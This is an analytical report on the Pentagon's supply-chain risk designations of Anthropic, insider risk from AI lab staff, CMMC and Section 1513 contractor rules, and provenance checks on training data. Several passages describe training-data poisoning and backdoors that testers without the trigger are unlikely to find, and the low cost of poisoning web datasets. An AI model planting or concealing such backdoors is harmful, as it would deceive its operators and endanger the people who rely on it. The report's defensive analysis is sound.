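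The formal designations followed within days, under two laws that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's organisations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told contractors not to use them in Pentagon work. As of September 2026, Anthropic was the only American company to have received such a designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

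| Law | Source of the risk | Court ruling | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Unlawful (California district court, 27 August) | Blocked by a permanent injunction |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | "Any person" who may sabotage, extract data from or "otherwise manipulate" a product | Lawful, by two votes to one (D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September) | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

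In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that an American company could be branded a potential adversary in this way (Fortune, 2026). In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

The appeals court in Washington considered the other law and reached the opposite result. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority relied on the restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude, which had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. It also relied on a disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The majority did not require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for threats such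 as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Some news reports said the California injunction had lifted the ban, but that injunction does not cover the second designation. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) therefore advises defence contractors to treat the ban as active.

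### The argument about foreign staff

Michael said in a declaration for the California case that many foreign nationals, including Chinese citizens, work on Anthropic's models, and that China's National Intelligence Law could compel them to help Beijing. The 2017 law requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work.

Critics of Microsoft's digital escorts had raised a similar concern about the company's engineers in China. Chinese police could visit those engineers at home, but they can't visit a Chinese researcher in San Francisco. The Chinese authorities would probably have to put pressure on the researcher through relatives, property or a wish to return. Citizenship is only a rough guide to who has such ties. For example, a naturalised American with parents in Shanghai may be easier to threaten than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has emigrated.

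The workforce does not seem to have been the reason for the designation. Michael had set out the Pentagon's case in a four-page memo on 2 March. In the passage the court quotes, he wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms, asked for a role in approving operations and used the negotiations for publicity, and when its leaders questioned a use of Claude during active operations. None of this concerns who works at the company. The workforce argument came later, so it is weaker evidence of what worried officials at the time, though it may still be sound.

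The argument could also have helped the government with a legal difficulty. Under § 3252 the risk has to come from an adversary, and Anthropic is an American company. Employees whom Beijing could compel would link the risk to a foreign adversary, so the government would not have to claim that Anthropic itself was hostile. Lin's August ruling instead depended on whether Anthropic might sabotage its own model, and she found no "articulable basis" for believing that it would.

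### Whether the argument singles out Anthropic

Anthropic's competitors also recruit researchers from abroad, including from China. To single out Anthropic on this ground, the Pentagon would need to show that the company had more foreign employees, gave them wider access or had weaker controls on them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government ended up relying on only one factor unique to Anthropic, "trust". The government conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Chinese law also applies to Chinese employees at the other laboratories, so Michael's different treatment of those laboratories depended on how far the Pentagon trusted their management.

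Trust in management is relevant to insider risk because the Pentagon can't watch a laboratory's researchers at work. It depends on the company to limit their access, notice odd behaviour and report problems. If officials believed that Anthropic's managers would hide an incident, they could reasonably worry more about its staff than about the same people at another company. But officials lost trust in Anthropic because it publicly refused contract terms, which is weak evidence about how well it supervises its engineers.

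Before the dispute, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had also given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The administrative record shows no concern before March 2026 that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. But a facility clearance does not mean investigators have checked everyone who helped train the base model, so it answers only part of Michael's concern.

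When Microsoft's use of engineers in China became public, the Pentagon tightened its rules for cloud suppliers but did not designate the company a supply-chain risk, and in May 2026 it agreed to use Microsoft's technology on classified networks. Microsoft had stopped using the engineers within days, whereas Anthropic refused the Pentagon's main demand. But that demand was about how the military could use Claude. In the negotiations described in the August ruling, the Pentagon did not ask Anthropic to change who worked on Claude.

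Section 3252 requires the defence secretary to consider less intrusive measures before excluding a supplier, and Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that he had. An obvious first step would have been for the Pentagon to ask for a list of the people able to alter Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, and to require Anthropic to vet them or move some of them to other work. If Anthropic had refused, the Pentagon's argument about the company's staff would have been much stronger.

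The appeals court's reasons, as MeriTalk reports them, would apply equally to a laboratory staffed entirely by Americans. The Pentagon's victory is therefore not a finding that foreign researchers make a model unsafe.

### Anthropic's reply and the limits of testing

Anthropic's filings describe limits that apply to all its employees, whatever their citizenship. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, declared that the company only hands over the model. Once the model is running on a Pentagon system, Anthropic can't see the questions users ask, change the model or switch it off. Anthropic can't patch a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before approving.

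These statements come from an executive of the company, but the government offered no evidence against them. Michael had written in a declaration of 17 March that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only updates. By the summer the government was describing the threat as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might deliver a new version it had already tampered with.

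A foreign researcher under pressure could do the same thing without the company's knowledge. Someone who prepares training data could add a few hundred poisoned examples months before delivery, without needing access to a military network. The Pentagon's control over deployment would help only if its testers noticed the change.

Lin gave this testing much weight because the government had not shown that it was inadequate. She had to decide on the evidence before her, but experiments with backdoors give less reason to trust such testing, since testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to use it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The appeals court's view of the technical point was closer to the experimental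 evidence. But every company that supplies a model trains it, so this reasoning would also put the Pentagon's other AI suppliers under suspicion.

The government also audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious changes, and did not claim in court to have found any.

### Linwei Ding and the evidence of espionage

The best-documented insider case at an American AI company involved theft. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, was a Google software engineer who worked on the data centres that train large models. Prosecutors said he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. He copied text from the files into a note-taking program on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid Google's checks. During one of his trips to China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office entrance to make it look as if he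 were at work.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The files described Google's specialised chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. While still working for Google, he had also become involved with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he founded.

The case partly supports Michael's concern, since a Chinese employee took valuable AI technology for the benefit of China and his employer did not notice for a long time. But the Chinese authorities did not need to invoke the intelligence law, because Ding apparently saw a business opportunity. A ban on Chinese staff would have stopped him. Blocking large uploads to personal accounts would have stopped him too, and would also work against an American with the same ambition.

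Other evidence also concerns theft. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). If the officials are right, the laboratories need more government help protecting their secrets, but it does not follow that the models they deliver are unreliable.

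Michael needs evidence of tampering to justify the designation, but the public espionage cases mostly provide evidence of theft. Excluding a supplier keeps the Pentagon from receiving a tampered model from that supplier. It would do almost nothing to prevent theft, which leaves the Pentagon's version unchanged. Theft would give China a capable model, or the knowledge to build one, and a copy to study for weaknesses. That loss would be serious, but much the same whether or not the Pentagon was a customer.

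Some remedies also differ. Limiting who can open the files containing a model's parameters helps against theft, but a researcher who is not allowed to download a model might still be able to add examples to its training set.

### The June 2026 export-control letter

On 12 June the Commerce Department, which administers export controls on most commercial technology, ordered Anthropic to disable two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. The date follows from Tech Jack Solutions' *Trump Says Anthropic Is No Longer a National Security Threat*.

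Under the usual "deemed export" rule in US export controls, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The rule normally exempts permanent residents, and whether an employer needs a licence depends on the technology and the country. An order covering foreign nationals in general is much broader than Michael's argument, which depended on a Chinese law. It would also deny access to a Canadian engineer, even though Chinese officials could not claim authority over him.

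The letter made some sense as a defence against theft, since people who can't use a model can't copy its answers or learn its abilities in detail. It was a poor defence against tampering, because an employee who had planted a backdoor during training would have finished before losing access, and colleagues who lost access could no longer help look for it. Foreign researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour would also have had to stop.

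On 19 June Trump told Axios that he no longer regarded Anthropic or its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a national security threat. The Commerce Department later withdrew the letter. Neither the remark nor the withdrawal cancelled the supply-chain designations, which were separate measures.

Anthropic had itself applied a nationality rule to customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reported that in September 2025 the company stopped serving companies majority-owned from China, including their operations in other countries. Its stated reason was that subsidiaries could use its technology and help military applications. Unlike a company controlled from Beijing, an individual researcher has no owner who can give orders, and a laboratory can supervise an employee far more closely than a customer.

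### Government help with vetting

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 takes a different approach from the June letter and provides for the government to help AI laboratories vet their staff. This could fill a gap, because an employer can confirm a degree, call a former manager and search public records, but can't ask an intelligence agency whether an applicant's previous institute works for the Chinese army. The employer may also miss a front company that officials already know about.

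Such information is hard to pass on. An agency may not be able to explain a warning without exposing its source, so the laboratory might reject an applicant for reasons that neither the laboratory nor the applicant can examine. Common Chinese names also make mistaken matches likely. A workable service would need a way to correct errors and a clear rule on whether the laboratory or the government makes the final decision. Many laboratories would be reluctant to let officials choose their researchers, especially after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

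The security-clearance system can't simply take over this vetting, because clearances are normally open only to citizens and most people who train a commercial model never see classified information.

Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, propose risk-based vetting by the laboratories, which they believe would protect national security while letting American companies continue to recruit the world's best researchers. The depth of a risk-based check depends on the potential harm, not on nationality alone. A laboratory might start with what each job allows a person to do. A website designer would need only an ordinary employment check. If an employee could copy a leading model's parameters, or change its training data without approval, the laboratory would ask about their finances, outside work and foreign ties, and repeat the questions every year or so.

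Citizenship could still count under such a system. A Chinese citizen with close family in China might need a longer interview and advice on what to do if an official contacted a relative. An American with large debts and an undisclosed consulting job would also get close attention. The laboratory could respond to a concern about someone by limiting that person's access instead of refusing to hire them.

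### Exclusion by nationality

If foreign staff were banned, the laboratories would lose some of their best people, possibly to competitors. A Chinese researcher whom no American laboratory will employ may well join a Chinese one, and could legally use their general expertise there. Researchers who stayed in the United States under suspicion might be less willing to report an approach from Chinese intelligence, for fear of losing their jobs.

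Nationality is also a poor test of who will cause harm. Jack Teixeira and the people who ran laptop farms for North Korea were Americans, and the impostors at the California defence contractor had passed as citizens, so a laboratory that screened by nationality would have admitted all of them.

Supporters of exclusion can reply that vetting looks mainly at a person's past, while coercion may begin later. A researcher may be honest and free of debt when interviewed, then learn a year later that the police have visited his parents. American investigators also have little chance of checking records in China, so they may know the least about the applicants of greatest concern. A ban is easy to apply and does not require judging anyone's character. The government already accepts this reasoning for clearances and for the Pentagon's most sensitive unclassified cloud data.

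This reply is strongest for the few jobs that involve classified data or the final training of a military version. The Pentagon could require citizens with clearances for these jobs, because one coerced employee could do severe damage. Since the jobs are few, it could lose some good candidates without much harm.

The reply is weaker for the base model. A ban on foreign employees would not affect the outside data companies and web authors who also contribute to the model. A laboratory would gain more by ensuring that no single person could alter the training data or copy the finished model unnoticed. Those controls would also give foreign researchers some protection from pressure, because they could truthfully say they were unable to do what was asked.

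## Section 1513 and contractor certification: the US rules

An American company that limits who can alter its training data does so largely by choice. The Pentagon's security rules for contractors protect government information on company computers, so they apply to training data only if it counts as government information. In December 2025 Congress used Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 to call for security rules for AI itself. These would cover training data and model parameters directly, but they will not bind a company until the Pentagon puts them into its contracts.

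### Protecting CUI and reporting incidents

The main duty comes from a standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. A company that handles CUI must meet 110 security requirements from NIST, the federal standards institute, on matters such as access control, system monitoring and incident response. If the company discovers a cyber incident that affects this information, it must report the incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours.

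Contractors must pass the clause down to every subcontractor that handles CUI, and each company reports incidents directly to the Pentagon. A third-tier labelling firm would therefore not have to persuade the AI company above it that something had gone wrong before reporting it.

Lighter rules apply to federal contract information, which is non-public information that the government provides, or that a company generates for the government, under a contract. Companies that hold this information must meet 15 basic requirements, such as limiting system access to authorised users and protecting systems against malicious code.

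MSLaw's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’* explains that the Pentagon moved and renumbered several of these rules in February 2026 but did not change the safeguarding and reporting duties. Contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf items remain exempt. If a ready-made dataset qualified as an off-the-shelf item, the Pentagon could buy it without imposing any of these clauses on the seller.

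None of the 110 requirements concerns whether a label is correct. Only a few concern people, and those let the company decide how to screen them.

### CMMC's levels and the suspended timetable

The Pentagon introduced CMMC to check whether companies meet these requirements. CMMC has three levels, and Morgan Lewis (2026) lists the number of requirements at each. Under the original plan, an outside assessor would have examined most companies with CUI every three years. According to Greenberg Traurig (2025), the Pentagon expected about 37 per cent of its suppliers to need Level 2, about 35 per cent with an outside assessment and 2 per cent without one.

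| Level | Information held | Requirements | Assessor in the original plan | What a contract may require now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company itself | Self-assessment |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | Usually an outside assessor | Self-assessment |
| 3 | CUI in the most sensitive programmes | 110 plus 24 more | The government | No Level 3 assessment |

Self-assessments began on 10 November 2025. Outside assessments were due to start a year later, in Phase 2, followed by Level 3 in 2027 and full implementation in 2028. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase 2, arguing that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work (MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*). The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* allow programme managers to ask only for self-assessments and tell officials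 to remove stricter requirements from existing contracts. The suspension was still in force when a House subcommittee held a hearing on 18 November.

A revision of the contract rules on 3 September wrote the pause into the Pentagon's purchasing instructions. Until 9 November 2028, contracts will include the CMMC clause only if a programme office decides that the contractor needs a particular level. From 10 November 2028, the clause will be automatic wherever a contractor's systems hold federal contract information or CUI. The date for full implementation has not moved, although Kiteworks' *CMMC Phase 2 Pause*, by a company that sells compliance software, describes the change as a two-year delay. The original timetable, which the National Law Review set out, also placed full implementation on 10 November 2028. The Pentagon has given up the outside assessments that would have started in the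 two years before that date.

Government assessors can still examine a contractor, and their findings override the company's own. The Pentagon has promised only "select" government assessments, so most companies can expect that nobody will check what they report.

The review that followed the suspension produced options but apparently no decision. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a Pentagon task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, which relayed that report at the end of October, lists clearer guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI, credit for work under other security schemes and a narrower restart of Phase 2. None of these had been approved. In November President Trump made Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon CIO who had ordered the pause, acting national cyber director. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO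 Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* could not establish whether she would keep her Pentagon job, so someone else may have to choose among the options.

### Unmarked and commercial data

All of these duties depend on the kind of information a company holds. Information counts as CUI only if it falls into a category on a government list and either the government has marked or identified it or the contractor has collected or produced it for the contract. Commercial satellite images, which anyone can buy, usually fall outside the listed categories. A labeller who receives only such images may therefore work on a highly sensitive project without any CUI rule applying.

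Labels differ from the images they describe because the labeller produces them for the contract. A set of boxes around mobile radars could belong to a protected category of military technical information even though the images do not. Somebody has to decide whether it does, but the AI company that orders the labels saves money if nobody does. It is easier to argue that labels made for the government, and a class list it has not published, are federal contract information, because they seem to fit the definition. If so, a labelling platform would have to meet at least the 15 basic requirements.

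The official guidance was not written for such material. The Internet Security Alliance's *AI and Cybersecurity in the Defense Industrial Base* (2026) argues that rules for handling documents and databases do not adequately cover training data or model parameters. The Alliance is an industry group whose chairman is head of information security at the contractor Leidos. The paper also warns that AI can combine unclassified pieces into a sensitive or even classified picture. Similarly, a thousand images held by a labeller could be harmless individually but sensitive together if they all show the same air base.

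Small manufacturers complain of the opposite problem. Witnesses at the November hearing told Congress that inconsistent marking leads companies to secure whole packages of data when only a small part needs protection (MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*). Allison Giddens, co-owner of a machining company in Georgia, wanted agencies to mark information accurately at the source. She also wanted subcontractors to be able to ask the government directly and get an answer by a deadline. Both changes would help with labelling training data too. But a subcontractor can only ask if it knows that the government is the customer, and the workers who labelled Maven's images in 2017 did not know this.

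### What Section 1513 covers

Section 1513 avoids the marking problem because it covers material based on its use in an AI system. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the defence secretary to develop a security framework for any AI system the Pentagon acquires and for "all associated components" in its development and deployment. The listed components include source code, model parameters, details of the training methods, the data used in development and the software that tests whether the system is trustworthy. Commercial images would be covered once somebody used them to train such a system, whether or not they were marked.

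Read literally, the definition even includes the web pages and human feedback used to train a commercial language model. The Pentagon could require the model's developer to document what it knows about the people who produced them.

The framework must address the main supply-chain risks: data poisoning, tampering by an adversary, and the exposure or theft of systems and data. It must also set out how organisations monitor their systems and report incidents. It covers physical security too, which would allow the Pentagon to regulate where labellers work as well as how they log in.

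The secretary must then amend the Pentagon's contract rules, or do something similar, so that "covered entities" follow the framework. A covered entity is one that has a contract "or other agreement" with the Pentagon under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered technology. The phrase "or other agreement" probably covers the prototype agreements that the Pentagon often uses with technology firms. Cloud companies that store or host a model under such an agreement would also be covered. Enabled Intelligence would very likely be covered too, because it has its own contract with a Pentagon agency to produce training data.

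A labelling platform that works for an AI company has no agreement with the Pentagon, and Section 1513 does not mention subcontractors. The Pentagon could still apply the rules to the platform with a flow-down clause, which requires contractors to pass obligations on to their subcontractors, as it does for controlled unclassified information (CUI). If officials copied the statutory definition without adding such a clause, the rules would cover only the prime contractor, while most people who label data work for companies further down the supply chain.

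### Contractors' staff and the insider-threat wording

The list of risks begins with those posed to and by the "workforce of the Department of Defense, including insider threat risks". On an ordinary reading, this workforce is the Pentagon's own military and civilian staff. Elsewhere the section refers to companies as "contractors" or "covered entities", which makes it harder to argue that Congress intended "workforce" to include their employees.

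The Pentagon may still include contractors' staff in the framework. The framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of security, and the listed items are only examples. The items on poisoning, tampering and theft apply no matter who causes the harm. The false engineer at the California contractor was not part of the Pentagon's workforce, but the files he downloaded could fall under the item on theft if they belonged to a covered AI system. An official could reasonably conclude that a framework against theft and poisoning needs rules on who may handle the data.

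But the section does not require that conclusion. An official who wanted to avoid a dispute with industry could write detailed rules on encryption and monitoring, add a training course for Pentagon employees, and leave employers to vet their own labellers. Congress could prevent this by adding "and of covered entities and their subcontractors" to the first item.

### The link to CMMC, costs and deadlines

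The framework must extend existing schemes, including CMMC, as far as feasible. This would spare companies a second set of inspectors, but it would tie the new rules to a programme that the Pentagon is reconsidering. If officials added AI requirements to CMMC today, a company could show that it met them by assessing itself.

Security must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering could cause, and the framework must prioritize the "most highly capable" systems of interest to cyber attackers. The strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems. These rules seem to have been written with large language models in mind. A vehicle-detection model is much less capable, but errors in its training data may affect targeting more directly. Officials would therefore have to weigh the consequences of failure as well as the model's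 general ability.

The secretary must also weigh the benefits of security against how much it would slow AI development. Requiring every labeller to wait eight months for a clearance would be hard to justify on that basis. A rule that companies record who set each label would delay the work far less.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. Its only deadline is for a progress update to Congress's defence committees, which was due by 16 June 2026, 180 days after enactment. The section does not require the Pentagon to publish the update, so the public might not learn of a delay.

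By the autumn, contract rules apparently still had no security requirement for AI systems. Kiteworks' account of the September revision covers CMMC, a court case and the sale of personal data, but mentions no such requirement. In July the Internet Security Alliance was still asking for a CMMC-style certificate for AI, and it wrote that no current policy instrument addressed the most urgent problems. It also wants Congress to use future defence acts to phase in AI security standards for cleared contractors. Those standards would cover companies like Enabled Intelligence but not labelling platforms without a clearance.

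Congress had not finished the fiscal 2027 act as of late November 2026, so it could still set a date. It may find it harder to track progress by asking the companies, because an executive order described in Defense Daily's *Trump Directs Federal Contractors To Work With White House* requires contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their federal work. They must also obey instructions to withhold material protected by executive privilege.

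### Sections 1512, 1532 and 1533

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) required the Pentagon to adopt a department-wide policy on the security of AI systems by 16 June 2026. The policy has to address threats including model tampering, data leakage and supply-chain attacks, and set standards for testing and auditing. The Pentagon also had to report on its existing practices to the two armed services committees by 31 August, identifying gaps in security and assessing the risks of AI software that staff use without permission.

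The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) attributes the language on data poisoning and on extending existing frameworks to Section 1512, but it appears in Section 1513 of the statute. The mistake could mislead readers about timing, because the Section 1512 policy has a deadline and the Section 1513 framework does not.

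Section 1532 bans the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI systems from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, and companies in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The secretary can grant waivers case by case for purposes such as research or counterterrorism. Because the ban is based on a system's origin, it does not stop the Pentagon from hiring an American data company that also sells to Chinese laboratories. A supplier that used a Chinese model to propose labels would be a harder case, because the Pentagon would acquire the labels but not the model.

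Another new rule does cover a supplier's other sales. According to Kiteworks, the September revision bars contracts with companies that sell or transfer certain personal data about Pentagon employees to anyone except the federal government, with narrow exceptions. Congress could take the same approach to advanced training products. A rule based on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies would be less dependable. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a July memo, tells contracting officers not to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company on the basis of its listing. Mercor reportedly sold training products to Alibaba, among other laboratories.

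Section 1533 creates a team to assess AI models. The team's framework will include performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements, and will apply to models the Pentagon develops or buys. This could give the armed services a common way to question suppliers about their data. They need one because tests of finished models can easily miss a backdoor.

### Which duties reach which tier

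In the hypothetical supply chain for the vehicle finder, the AI company held CUI but sent the labelling platform only commercial satellite images and the class list. The table shows which duties apply to each of the four tiers of companies, assuming nobody has marked the class list.

| Duty | Prime contractor | AI company | Labelling platform | Regional vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect CUI and report incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Yes, by flow-down | No | No |
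| Meet the 15 basic requirements | Yes | Yes | Arguably | Arguably |
| CMMC self-assessment, if the contract includes it | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 1, arguably | Level 1, arguably |
| Rules under Section 1513, once written | Yes | Only by flow-down | Only by flow-down | Only by flow-down |
| Disclose foreign ownership (proposed) | Above $5 million | Above $5 million | Probably exempt | Probably exempt |

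Suppose an intruder copies the class list from the platform's server. The platform has no duty to tell the Pentagon, and whether it must tell the AI company depends on their commercial contract. If the agency had marked the list as CUI, both the platform and the vendor would have had to meet all 110 requirements before receiving it and to report the theft within 72 hours. Many crowdwork platforms could not comply, since their workers use their own computers at home, so the AI company would probably have had to choose another supplier.

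The "arguably" entries could be useful to a buyer. Under the 15 basic requirements, a company must identify the users of its systems and verify their identities. The regional vendor let two workers share a login, which would break that rule and give the companies above it grounds to act. At present, though, the vendor would assess its own compliance. MSLaw notes that a contractor must confirm that its subcontractor complies before awarding the work, but a busy manager at the platform may accept a signed statement.

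The Pentagon proposed the foreign-ownership rule in May 2026, and it is not yet final. Bradley's *Unclassified Defense Contractors* explains that the rule would extend foreign-ownership disclosure to companies without clearances, at any tier, for contracts and subcontracts worth more than $5 million. These companies would use the same form as those seeking a facility clearance. Commercial services are generally exempt, and labelling satellite images may well count as a commercial service. The vendor's subcontract would probably also fall below the $5 million threshold.

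Even if every entry in the table were "yes", none of these duties would stop a labeller with a valid account from entering false labels.

### Industry's objections

The Pentagon received over 1,100 responses, totalling more than 10,000 pages, when it asked for comments on CMMC. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half supported the pause, and that critics of the scheme emphasised its effect on smaller businesses. The respondents were self-selected and would benefit from cheaper rules.

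Lyndon Lattie, who runs a company of five people, told the House subcommittee that he had received a quote of just under $200,000 to prepare for Level 2 certification, pay an assessor and fix any faults. For a labelling company, the same bill would add half to the $400,000 that a million labels cost at American wages, but only 5 per cent to the cost of 10 million labels. Such a fixed cost favours large suppliers and could exclude small firms with a rare skill, such as transcribing Somali.

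Much of that money would go on security measures that the contract already requires. According to Hive Systems, Federal News Network obtained internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses, in which companies frequently mentioned software licences, specialised systems, documentation and doubts about which information needed protection. Some also complained about the price of outside assessments. Suspending the assessments removes only the assessment fees, unless companies also neglect the required security measures.

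Lattie, who did not want lower standards, and another witness proposed secure online environments where suppliers could work with sensitive data without building their own systems. This would suit labelling better than manufacturing, because Giddens's machinists also need printed drawings next to their machines. The Pentagon would then pay for one well-guarded system instead of dozens.

The Internet Security Alliance wants certification for AI, but its board raised the more basic objection that CMMC may never have been shown to improve security. The group insists that any successor to CMMC must measure outcomes from the start. It ranks regulation last among eight AI risks to defence companies and rates data poisoning and supply-chain dependence as high. Its members therefore seem to worry more about ineffective rules than about additional ones.

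### False claims of compliance

The case for outside assessment is that companies that assess themselves may falsely claim to comply. On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced that two affiliated defence and aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, would pay $13 million to settle allegations that they had falsely claimed to meet cybersecurity requirements. The allegations cover contracts and subcontracts for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA between January 2018 and October 2024.

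According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the companies allegedly lacked required security plans for much of that time and did not submit accurate assessments. They also allegedly kept engineering documents, including protected military information, with a cloud provider without ensuring it met federal standards. The Justice Department did not identify any particular breach. The companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The accounts do not mention AI data.

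The alleged failures lasted almost seven years, and the case began with a whistleblower rather than an inspection. Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026) calls the settlement the department's largest over cybersecurity under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly charge the government on false grounds. An outside assessor would probably have noticed a missing security plan on the first visit.

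One settlement does not show how common the problem is, but two surveys from August 2026 suggest it may not be rare. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, reported that contractors had grown more confident of their compliance while their ability to prove it lagged. The surveys came from Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which both sell compliance services and would profit from stricter checks. A third survey, by the security firm Redspin, found that most respondents had obtained Level 2 certification or were still working towards it despite the pause (MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*).

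Supporters of self-assessment can point out that the threat of prosecution eventually worked against ILC. Kiteworks puts the penalty at $14,308 to $28,619 for each false claim, which can add up for a company that submits many invoices. But this kind of enforcement needs an insider who knows what the company promised the government. Workers at a labelling platform are the most likely to notice shared logins or copied images, but if they don't know the work is for the Pentagon, they can't tell that anyone has lied to it.

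Outside assessment would be more useful for military AI if CMMC assessors, who look at a company's computers and records, also examined its work. At a labelling supplier, they could insert some wrong labels and see whether the company finds them. This test would produce the kind of measured result the Internet Security Alliance asks for.

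## Technical checks on training data and what they can catch

Planting wrong labels would test whether a supplier's reviewers catch errors, but showing who entered a label, or whether someone changed it after delivery, takes records and cryptography. The main official advice on using both is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA, and the cyber agencies of Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

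The advice is not binding. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), only "encouraged" defence contractors and federal bodies to review it. The Pentagon could make parts of it compulsory through the framework that Section 1513 requires.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing a single pixel or letter produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The AI company in the vehicle-finder example could calculate the hash of its labels when they arrive and again before training. If the two hashes match, the labels have not changed in between.

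A hash does not show who made the file, and an intruder who can replace the labels may also be able to replace the hash stored beside them. A digital signature makes such a swap detectable. The signer's software calculates the file's hash and turns it into a signature using a private key, which nobody else should know. The recipient's software then checks that the signature fits the file using the signer's public key, which anyone may have. The check fails if someone has altered the file or signed it with a different key.

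Suppose a labeller marks a launcher as a lorry and signs the record. The signature proves that someone used the labeller's key and that the label has not changed since it was signed. It does not prove that the label was right or who was at the keyboard. A certificate authority can confirm that a key belongs to a named person, but the two workers who shared a login at the regional vendor would also share a key, and the impostors at the California contractor would have received working keys in other people's names.

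### Provenance records

The NSA recommends signing the original data and having each person who later changes it sign the change. The records go into an append-only ledger, a database that accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits to old ones. Even a routine alteration, such as cropping or flipping an image, becomes a new entry. Whenever developers open the database for a training run, they check its certificate. If the check fails, they stop the run and audit the whole database.

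These measures work well against someone who tampers with finished data. If a maintenance script deleted every picture of a launcher in snow, the ledger would still list the missing files. An engineer with a valid account could add false examples through the normal procedure, but the ledger would show which account had added them. If the model later overlooked launchers at one air base, an investigator could list everyone who had labelled pictures of the base, and the developers could retrain the model without a suspect's labels.

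This works only if the records identify individual workers. A labelling platform might prefer to sign each delivery once, as a company, because that is cheaper and keeps its workforce private. The signature would then prove only that the delivery had arrived intact from the platform, and the investigator would have to ask the platform who labelled what, possibly years later.

NSA also recommends encrypting data, sorting it by sensitivity and restricting access accordingly. These measures reduce the number of people who can steal or alter data, but labellers must still be able to open images and label them.

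### Poisoned data in the 2025 guidance

Hashes are an almost complete defence against an attacker who buys expired web addresses in a dataset of links. If the compiler of the list publishes a hash for every file, users can discard any file that no longer matches. According to the NSA, gaining control of enough of a dataset to poison it often costs about $1,000, and sometimes as little as $60.

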